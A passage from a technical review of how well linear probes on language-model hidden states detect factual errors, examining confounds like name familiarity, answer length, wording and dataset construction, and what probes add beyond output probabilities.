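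The first measure is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is neuron *i*'s share of the activity. It is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 1/n if *n* neurons share it equally. The second is the entropy of the shares. The better of the two had an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Picking the best layer inflates such figures, but when Brzezinka shuffled the labels for athletes and repeated the selection, 95% of the best results were below about 0.74.

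Invented names might stand out because they look odd, so obscure real names serve as a control. The label-free measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, which oddness can't explain. They also separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should have known almost nothing about either group. Some of the signal therefore probably comes from the form of the names.

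Recognising a name was not enough to answer correctly. For each of the 42 famous athletes, Brzezinka sampled five answers and counted the athlete as fully correct only if all five passed:

| Model | Probe AUROC, famous vs invented | Fully correct, strict marking | Fully correct, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
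| Bielik 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The small models often identified the athlete and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict marking also penalized answers cut off by the 64-token limit, which is one reason for the lenient version. Under both marking schemes, reliability rose steeply with model size while the familiarity signal stayed near its maximum. Familiarity itself may still improve with size, because telling famous names from invented ones is too easy a test to reveal any improvement.

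Brzezinka then trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly about a given famous athlete. In the eight comparisons where the model was right about at least eight athletes and wrong about at least eight, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and in three of them the probe did no better than one trained on shuffled labels. The 0.93 came from Bielik 11B, which was wrong about only 9 athletes and right about 33. The hidden states may contain some information about correctness, but 42 athletes are too few to establish it.

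The second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used a finer scale and twelve models from the Bielik, PLLuM, Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families. It sorted 1,200 real Polish people and cities into ten equal groups by a year's page views on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented names. The familiarity probe was trained to separate the three most-viewed groups from the invented names. Among real names, its score rose with page views in the Bielik and PLLuM models, which had extra training on Polish text, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 (1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation). In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was never above 0.11. It was 0.36 in PLLuM's 8-billion-parameter model but 0.19 in the Llama model it was built from, so the score seems to depend on the text a model was trained on.

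The probe was trained without correctness labels, yet its score predicted which real names Bielik 11B would usually get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. The AUROC was 0.72 for PLLuM's 12-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for Qwen3-14B, but the Qwen result is less informative because that model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 names. Bielik 11B's accuracy rose from 6% in the least-viewed group of names to 68% in the most-viewed one. On questions like these, a correctness probe could reach an AUROC of 0.76 by learning only familiarity.

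Brzezinka also tested whether popularity alone explained the result. After controlling for page views and type of entity, the familiarity score still helped predict errors for Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). But page views are only a rough measure of how often a name appeared in a model's training data. A better measure of familiarity would also help predict errors after these controls, so the result doesn't show that the probe reads correctness.

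Familiarity can also affect whether a model answers at all. Gemma-4 was the only one of the four model families that declined to answer. Brzezinka added a familiarity direction to the 12-billion-parameter version's hidden states, or subtracted it, as the model wrote. Making famous athletes seem unfamiliar raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Making obscure and invented athletes seem familiar eliminated refusals, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. A probe that reads this direction would detect something that can change the model's behaviour, but not whether an answer is true.

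Earlier results show that familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Simhi and colleagues' probes still separated errors from correct answers even when the model had reliably answered every question before. Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, also removes differences in how familiar the subject is, but the answers themselves can still differ in familiarity. "Sydney" is a more familiar name than "Canberra", so a probe that scored familiar names higher would get Australia's capital wrong.

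### Length

Longer answers have more room for mistakes. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an error, 23% of five-sentence answers would contain at least one, but 64% of twenty-sentence answers would. A probe that reads an answer's last token could detect the answer's length.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well length alone predicts errors, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o mini marked the answers. The researchers compared existing error detectors with scores that use only the number of tokens, either in one answer or in ten sampled answers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three datasets:

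| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers vary. Its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may have measured little besides length. For semantic entropy, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.63. The table shows how much a probe could gain by using length, but it doesn't show that probes do so, because none of these detectors is a trained correctness probe.

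Length can also distort the labels. Many earlier evaluations marked answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference, and counted a score below 0.3 as wrong. A correct answer that adds an explanation can then fail because most of its words are not in the reference. All of Mistral's answers longer than 100 tokens scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. On questions people had typed into Google, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral was 0.87 with ROUGE labels but 0.67 with labels from GPT-4o mini. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no facts, raised the measured AUROC on the same questions from 0.85 to 0.96. Such labels would do more damage to a trained probe, because it would be both trained and tested on them.

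Two 2026 papers found less dependence on length. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) studied a score based on the entropy *H* of the 100 most likely options for an answer's first meaningful token. The score is 1 − H / log 100, so it is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The score's correlation with answer length was between −0.11 and −0.25 across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of trivia questions.

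Wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident, which would produce a negative correlation even if length had no effect on the score. Gabriel and Wang therefore calculated the partial correlation, which removes what correctness explains. If *c* is the score, *l* the length and *y* the correctness label, the partial correlation is

(r_cl − r_cy·r_ly) / √((1 − r_cy²)(1 − r_ly²)),

where each *r* is an ordinary correlation. For example, if correctness correlates at 0.5 with the score and −0.3 with length, it accounts for a correlation of −0.15 between the two, and a measured value of −0.15 would shrink to zero. On PopQA, the partial correlations were between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA they were still −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.17 for Mistral-7B, but only −0.05 for Qwen2.5-7B.

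This test shows that the score has little to do with length among answers that are equally correct. It doesn't directly show how well the score predicts errors among answers of equal length. Length is also easier to rule out for this score because the score comes from the first token, before the model has written the rest of the answer.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared answers of similar length. They used RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, in which human annotators marked every claim that the document didn't support. An answer with at least one marked claim counted as a hallucination. For Llama-2-13B, the share of hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. The number of tokens predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher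 than any of the uncertainty scores they tested on that model.

Within each fifth, token count had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. On Mistral-7B, the probability of the whole answer, one of the best uncertainty scores, still had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in every fifth, so it reflected more than length. On the two Llama-2 models, it was near chance or worse once length was roughly constant. Researchers therefore need to repeat this control for each model.

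Neither paper tested a trained correctness probe, and the few direct comparisons gave mixed results. Lu found that probes follow a model's own judgement of its answers, even after adjusting for length. But in the looped language model, a selector that used only surface features such as length chose correct answers about as often as the probe did.

### Wording and text likelihood

Surface confidence is how certain an answer sounds when its wording is fluent, assertive and free of hedges. It differs from output confidence, because a model can phrase an unlikely guess as a plain fact. If a model hedged only when it was likely to be wrong, a probe could succeed just by detecting the hedges.

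Wrong answers are often as assertive as right ones. Brzezinka had another language model check 2,520 of the Bielik models' answers about athletes, a third of whom did not exist. It found that all the answers were direct assertions except two refusals and one hedged answer. A probe on those answers could therefore gain almost nothing from detecting hedging.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found that the probability of the text was not much more help. Qwen3-1.7B gave the tokens of its correct answers an average probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.86 for answers that were wrong or refused the question. The five wrong answers with the highest averages all had about 0.95. The refusals were also fluent and had high probabilities, so it would be hard to tell an admission of ignorance from a confident mistake by token probability alone.

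Likelihood is a more serious confound for ready-made statements, because true sentences are usually more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark designed two tests of this. The first uses a dataset of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on these texts can learn to separate likely from unlikely endings, but its training data contains no true or false statements. If ordinary truth probes detect only likelihood, this probe should separate true from false statements as well as they do.

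The second test uses negated statements, whose likelihood is negatively correlated with their truth. For statements about what Spanish words mean, the correlation between LLaMA-2-70B's log-probabilities and truth was 0.95, but it was −0.89 for the negated versions, an even sharper reversal than for statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes for LLaMA-2-70B often still worked on negated statements, so something other than likelihood must explain their success. Probes also generalised better in larger models.

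The result depends on the layer as well as the model. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was nearly opposite to the corresponding direction for their negated versions. In later layers the two directions were perpendicular, and later still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a hidden state may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China, before it represents whether the sentence is true. A probe that reads association would fail on negations, which could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probe did worse than guessing on them. Training on both versions of each statement discourages a probe from reading association, since association then predicts the label no better than chance.

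Even the last word of a sentence can be a confound. When Marks and Tegmark used the hidden states at the final word, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false. They avoided this by using the hidden states at the full stop instead.

Another control is to train a probe on a different model's activations for the same text. Azaria and Mitchell did this with BERT, an older and smaller language model, in the experiments on true and false statements described earlier. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work and reports that the BERT probe was 54% accurate on unseen topics, compared with 83% for the best layer of Llama 2-7b. So the wording of the statements wasn't enough for a probe on just any model to succeed. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, the gap was smaller, with AUROCs of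 0.61 for BERT and 0.77 for OPT-6.7b.

Servedio and colleagues still thought the original statements were too easy. Swapping in random values had produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would rarely write such a sentence, so a probe could reject it for being implausible rather than untrue.

They built harder examples using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so likely text has low perplexity. For each fact, they put every alternative value from the dataset into the sentence and computed each version's perplexity under the model being tested. They favoured low-perplexity versions when choosing the false statement. If the true version was not among the most likely, they dropped the fact because they reasoned that the model probably didn't know it. This makes the false statements more like mistakes the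 model might make, although true statements may still be somewhat more likely on average.

Servedio and colleagues also built a dataset from the models' own answers to questions. For OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, they conclude that the earlier findings partly hold, but that probes still have difficulty generalising to text the model has generated. Most uses of a correctness probe involve generated text, so success on ready-made statements is weak evidence that a probe will be useful.

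### Dataset construction

Someone who writes wrong answers for a benchmark may leave clues in them that a model's own mistakes would not contain. This matters because researchers often collect hidden states by *teacher forcing*. They feed the model a fixed text and record its activations or probabilities at each token, instead of letting it choose what comes next. If the model wrote the text itself in reply to the same prompt, teacher forcing recreates the hidden states it had while writing. Agnimo and colleagues, for example, used teacher forcing to recover the token probabilities of answers that their three models had written earlier. If a person or another model wrote the text, a probe may learn to recognise clues to how the false answers were made.

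Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, use "teacher-forced" more narrowly, for benchmarks that put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. Four of the six datasets they examined in May 2026 were teacher-forced. In the other two, which they call "live", a model wrote its answers freely and someone labelled them afterwards. They compared 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and repeated the main comparisons on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

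Their control is a score that looks only at how similar the words of the hallucinated answer are to those of the reference answer. It uses no language model. The table compares it with the answer's average log-probability and two trained probes. SAPLMA is the name of Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu reduce to a linear probe on one layer. Their own probe, DRIFT, uses the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. The figures are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

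| Dataset | Type | Word similarity | Log-probability | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Teacher-forced | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | Teacher-forced | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Legal | Teacher-forced | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | Teacher-forced | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | Live | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | Live | – | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

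The word-similarity score is computed from the reference answer, which a working error detector doesn't have. A high value shows that the texts contain a clue, but a given probe may not use it. SAPLMA, for instance, was close to chance on HaluEval even though the clue there was almost perfect. More direct evidence comes from a rerun of DRIFT on HaluEval in which the model wrote its own answers and the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model's own mistakes were subtler, but the 0.96 was clearly a poor guide to how the probe would do on them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that teacher forcing inflates scores by up to 0.43.

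Of the methods tested, only SAPLMA and DRIFT were consistently reliable on both TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Across all twelve models, both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, while on TruthfulQA SAPLMA averaged 0.71 and DRIFT 0.67. Most methods that used no correctness labels were close to chance on TruthfulQA.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu give the word-similarity score on HaluBench as 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another, so it is unclear how free of clues the dataset is. The probes beat even the higher score by 0.14. But a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.73 on HaluBench, which may mean the two datasets share some clue.

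Both probes failed on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their own results include a 0.78 for a method that measures how activations vary across ten sampled answers. RAGTruth's labels depend on whether a document supports the answer, so a probe that detects factual knowledge might well fail on it. The answers also came from six other models, including Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. The probes were therefore reading how Llama-3.3-70B processed text from other models, which is a different task from detecting its own mistakes.

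A probe could predict correctness from a question's wording, such as a mention of 2025, because many test sets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. To prevent this, Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions that includes some about obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of these wrong.

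Kazei trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and compared them with four classifiers that had no access to the model. The simplest used the words of the question, and another used features such as its length and any year it mentioned. A third added the question's subject area, and the fourth also added its category (well-known, obscure or after the cutoff). On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions from before the cutoff and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between test splits, so none of these differences is clear on its own, although resampling supported a small gain on the full set.

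The hidden states added more when the task was to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question or give a wrong answer. The probe beat the best classifier by 7.4 points on this task. Kazei argues that refusing is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must contain it, whereas correctness also depends on the world. Kossen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for entropy.

The gain for correctness isn't small for every model. On balanced sets of questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best classifier by 21 to 25 points. On PopQA, the gain was 25 points for Llama but 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Most of Llama's gain remained when Kazei left out refusals. When Kazei tested the Llama probe on a different dataset, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label.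 Kazei points out that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

Some of Llama's large gain may still come from familiarity. The hidden state shows how well a particular model knows the name in a question, which the words alone don't. Familiarity also carries over from one subject to another, as Brzezinka's probes had average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 when trained on one type of name and tested on another. So a probe that beats every prompt-based classifier and keeps working on new datasets could still be reading whether the model recognises the subject of the question.

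## How much does a probe add to the model's output probabilities?

A probe that detects only familiarity can still catch errors, but so can the model's output probabilities. Researchers test what a probe adds by comparing a predictor that uses only the outputs with one that uses both the outputs and the hidden state.

### Repackaging

Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let S be the available output information, such as token probabilities and agreement among samples, and let H be the hidden state. A probe merely repackages the outputs if H does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about Y that remains after taking S into account:

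I(Y; H | S) = Ent(Y | S) − Ent(Y | S, H) = 0,

where Ent(Y | S) is the entropy of Y given S.

A high AUROC doesn't show that a probe has found anything about correctness beyond what is already in the model's output probabilities. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so any information they contain about correctness is also in that state. A good probe on that state should therefore predict correctness at least as well as the probabilities do, even if it uses no additional information.

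Hidden states also retain information about the probabilities of earlier tokens. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), linear regression on the hidden state at a text's last token recovered much of the text's average log-probability. Adding that log-probability as an input to a grammaticality probe made little difference, presumably because the probe could already read it from the hidden state. A correctness probe could pick up the same information. However, this test only shows that the log-probability adds little to the hidden state. Finding out whether a probe merely repackages the output probabilities requires testing whether the hidden state adds anything to them.

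*Conditional probing* (2021) describes how to measure what the hidden state adds to the output probabilities. Researchers train one probe on the output probabilities alone, with zeros in place of the hidden state, and another on both together. The improvement in prediction is what the hidden state adds. Comparing a probe on the hidden state with a probe on the output probabilities is not enough, because the two may catch different errors, so the hidden state can predict less well on its own and still improve the combined probe.

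The result always depends on the type of probe. The model computes H from the text of the question and answer, so if S includes that text, S determines H completely and I(Y; H | S) is exactly zero, even if the hidden states mark every error. But a small classifier can't work out from the raw text everything a large model can, so the hidden states may still help it. In that case, the measured gain shows how much easier H makes the task, not how much information exists only in H.

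A probe's gain over S is evidence that it reads something beyond belief only if S already measures belief well. Suppose S contains only the probability of one particular wording, while the hidden state reflects how often the model would give that answer in any wording (the answer mass). The probe would then improve on S by reading the answer mass, which still measures only the model's belief.

### Better calibration without new information

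A probe can beat the model's probabilities on some measures just by rescaling them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9, and 70 of them are correct. It gives another 100 answers 0.6, and 40 are correct. A probe trained on correctness labels could learn to output 0.7 for the first group and 0.4 for the second.

A cut-off of 0.5 on the model's probabilities accepts all 200 answers and classifies 110 (55%) correctly. The probe rejects the second group and classifies 130 (65%) correctly. But this gain comes only from the difference between the two groups, which the probabilities already showed. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.65 because both rank the first group above the second.

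The same is true of any recalibration that keeps the scores in order, so AUROC is a better measure than accuracy for this comparison. But some common forms of recalibration, such as temperature scaling, can change the order. Temperature scaling raises every option's probability to the same power and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the top answer to one question has a probability of 0.6 against a single rival at 0.4, and the top answer to another has 0.5 against fifty rivals at 0.01 each. Squaring and rescaling turns the 0.6 into 0.69 and the 0.5 into 0.98, which reverses their order. A probe could therefore have a higher AUROC than the top probability just by using how the rest of the probability is spread, which is also output information.

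### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Li and colleagues built a much stronger baseline than a single probability. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier from a public catalogue. The other task was multiple choice. The baseline combined five blocks of information:

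- which identifier or option the model chose
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- generation signals, including token probabilities, entropy and agreement among repeated responses
- the text of the prompt

They combined the blocks by *stacking*. A separate logistic regression predicts errors from each block, and another logistic regression learns how much weight to give each of the five predictions. It learns this from answers that the five predictors were not trained on, so it doesn't give too much weight to a predictor that has merely memorised its training data. Li and colleagues then added the prediction of a linear probe on the hidden state as a sixth input and measured the conditional gain,

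gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S).

The hidden states came from a layer 70% of the way through each model, at the answer letter or averaged over the tokens of the identifiers. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden state | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
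| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

All four gains are above zero, so the probes added information beyond this particular set of outputs. But a probe with a high AUROC may add almost nothing. Qwen's recall probe had an AUROC of 0.94 by itself and raised the baseline by less than 0.002. Qwen's multiple-choice probe had a much lower AUROC but added about 18 times as much.

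The recall result is weak evidence about correctness in general, because a response was marked wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness was marked correct. The same identifiers also appeared in both the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were invented. For Qwen, using the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826.

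Li and colleagues wanted to test the probe on entirely new identifiers, but 99% of the responses were linked by shared prompts or identifiers, so a clean split was impossible. In a modified version of the task, they divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four. The baseline for Qwen fell to 0.8094, and the gain rose to 0.0285, about the same as on multiple choice. The tiny gain in the main test is therefore probably due more to the task than to recall itself.

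On multiple choice, nearly all of the baseline's performance came from the generation signals. For Qwen, they had an AUROC of 0.8256 by themselves, slightly higher than the full baseline's 0.8198. The other four blocks were close to chance, and combining them with the generation signals seems to have added some noise. About 0.006 of the 0.029 gain therefore just makes up for what the baseline lost in stacking.

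The generation signals are also an imperfect measure of the model's belief. They included the probabilities of the four answer letters, but the researchers estimated agreement from only six responses per question. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.65, an estimate of that probability from six independent samples has a standard error of about 0.19. A probe that measured the probability more precisely could add to the baseline without detecting anything about truth.

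### Weak baselines and large gains

Removing the generation signals shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In the multiple-choice results below, the gain becomes several times larger while the combined predictor gets worse:

| Baseline | Outputs | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all five blocks | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Qwen, no generation signals | 0.568 | 0.825 | 0.257 |
| Llama, all five blocks | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
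| Llama, no generation signals | 0.560 | 0.782 | 0.222 |

A paper that compared Qwen's probe with the text of the questions and answers could report a gain of 0.257, but most of that gain comes from information that token probabilities and repeated samples already provide.

For multiple choice, even the full baseline's text block contained only the option the model had chosen, not the rest of its response. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, but half of Llama's responses were 886 characters or longer. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the probe's gain for Llama fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (95% interval 0.0264 to 0.0515), while its gain for Qwen barely changed. About a third of the probe's apparent gain for Llama was therefore available from simple word and character counts of Llama's explanation. A stronger text classifier, such as another language model,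 might extract more, but Li and colleagues did not try one.

The gain from hidden states also depended on the baseline in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Among 412 answers with no stated result in the first 48 tokens, hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features. In a related comparison whose baseline also included the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the later hidden states added only 0.049 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.089). Much of their information about correctness may therefore have been present before the model began to answer.

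The gain can look too small if the probe is weak, or too large if the baseline is weak. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. The network often failed to finish training within the allotted time, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the hidden states lacked additional information.

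A better probe doesn't necessarily add much more. In Qwen's recall task, Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a sentence stating that it exists and read the hidden state from that sentence. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

### Comparing gains over different baselines

A baseline with an AUROC of 0.9889 leaves room for a gain of at most 0.0111. To compare gains over weak and strong baselines, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides the gain by the *headroom*, the difference between what the baseline's information can predict and what the full input can predict. The paper does this for R², the share of variation that a predictor explains. For a rough equivalent with AUROC, we can divide each gain by the distance from the baseline to 1:

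| Model and task | Gain | Distance to 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.0016 | 0.0111 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.0040 | 0.0288 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.0289 | 0.1802 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.0387 | 0.2311 | 17% |

The gains now look much more alike, with the hidden states closing about a sixth of the gap to a perfect AUROC in each case, although the interval for Qwen's recall gain runs from about 5% to 25%. These shares may be too low, because a perfect AUROC is often unattainable when some reference answers are wrong and some errors may be undetectable from the question and answer. The absolute gains still matter, since an improvement of 0.0016 has little practical value however small the remaining gap.

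### Controlling for confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured the overlap between probes and output confidence in many more models, but his probes had a different target, *per-token loss*. This is −log P(next token), where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in a text. It doesn't measure whether the text is true. If a model gives nearly all the probability to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", the loss is high when the next word is "Canberra", even though the sentence is then true, and low when the next word is "Sydney".

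Carmichael trained linear probes on hidden states from Wikipedia text and measured the rank correlation between their scores and the loss. He then computed the partial correlation, controlling for the highest next-token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%.

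The true overlap with the outputs is probably larger. The highest probability is only one feature of the next-token distribution, and another obvious one is the entropy. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the entropy is exactly the loss one should expect. Carmichael added it as a further control for three models:

| Model | No controls | Highest probability and vector length | Entropy added |
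|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.514 | 0.289 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.650 | 0.240 | 0.103 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.175 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

With entropy included, the controls removed 59%, 84% and 80% of the correlation. These percentages describe how much a correlation shrinks and are not shares of information.

Poor calibration doesn't explain the remaining correlation. Carmichael also controlled for the predictions of a small neural network that could learn any smooth relationship between the loss and the first two controls, and the correlation for GPT-2 was still 0.319. In another test, he trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden states. Controlling for its predictions as well cut the correlation at GPT-2's best layer from 0.288 to 0.140. The middle layer therefore contained information about the loss that this network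 didn't recover from the last layer.

### Differences between models

The correlation that remained after controlling for confidence varied widely, even within the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data and similar training procedures. It was about 0.10 for the three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 for the other six. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a model with 1 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.246, while models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both had about 0.11.

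Carmichael then compared saved copies of two Pythia models from different points in training. Early on, the correlation was about 0.30 in both the 1-billion-parameter and the 1.4-billion-parameter model. By the end, it had fallen to 0.246 in the smaller model and 0.106 in the larger one, even though the larger model had become better at predicting text. Better prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will find more.

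Training seems to matter as well as architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same hidden-state size, but their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093.

Carmichael's title says that architecture determines the result, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. All three low-scoring Pythia models have 24 layers and 16 heads, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The correlation also fluctuated during training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it was 0.113 at step 32,000, 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.125 at step 128,000. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how much of the difference between architectures is due to chance.

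We also can't infer from this correlation how useful a correctness probe will be. Llama 3.1 8B scored much lower than Qwen2.5-7B on Carmichael's measure (0.093 against 0.255), but in Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, hidden states added more for the instruction-tuned Llama than for the instruction-tuned Qwen. A low score on one target therefore doesn't rule out useful information about another.

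### Errors caught on question answering

Carmichael also applied the probes to question answering without retraining them. He used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exam questions) and TruthfulQA. He flagged the 20% of answers that the probe scored as most doubtful and, separately, the 20% with the lowest output confidence. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the probe alone caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. The other two were Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (6.6%) and on MedQA (4.1%).

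Random flags would also catch some of the errors that output confidence misses. If output confidence catches 35% of errors, flagging 20% of answers at random will catch about a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13% of all errors. Carmichael calculated the same random rate, 13.0%, for GPT-2 on ordinary text, where the probe caught 14.9%. He didn't calculate it for question answering, so the catches there are no evidence that the probe did better than chance.

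A separate test covered only confident false answers on TruthfulQA. The probes' AUROCs were 0.499 for Qwen, 0.568 for Mistral and 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini, so they performed at or near chance on the errors that output confidence is most likely to miss. This seriously limits probes trained to predict loss, because training on text full of popular falsehoods rewards a model for expecting them. Probes trained on correctness labels may do better. Tan and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC of 0.81 on self-consistent errors.

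### The answers a model is most confident about

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the study that measured how often two models accept the same false claim, also tested whether its probes had learned anything beyond confidence. For each of the 15 models, the researchers kept the half of the claims on which the model's probability of saying "Yes" was furthest from 0.5. On those claims, they subtracted the AUROC of the "Yes" probability from the AUROC of the probe:

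| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Median difference, mass-mean | Median difference, logistic | Llama-405B, mass-mean / logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 | +0.03 / +0.06 |
| RTE | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 / +0.02 |
| IMDB | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| BoolQ | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.02 / +0.01 |
| Marks and Tegmark's statements | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.02 / +0.02 |

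On TruthfulQA, both types of probe beat the model's output probabilities for every model. This is direct evidence that a probe can separate true from false claims better than the model's confidence does, even where the model is confident. But the differences were small on several other datasets, and for Llama-405B they were small on every dataset.

The researchers suggest that the probes added little on IMDB, BoolQ and RTE because models are usually right on these datasets when they are confident. That can't be the whole explanation, because confident errors were rarest on Marks and Tegmark's statements, where the logistic probes did better than on any other dataset except TruthfulQA.

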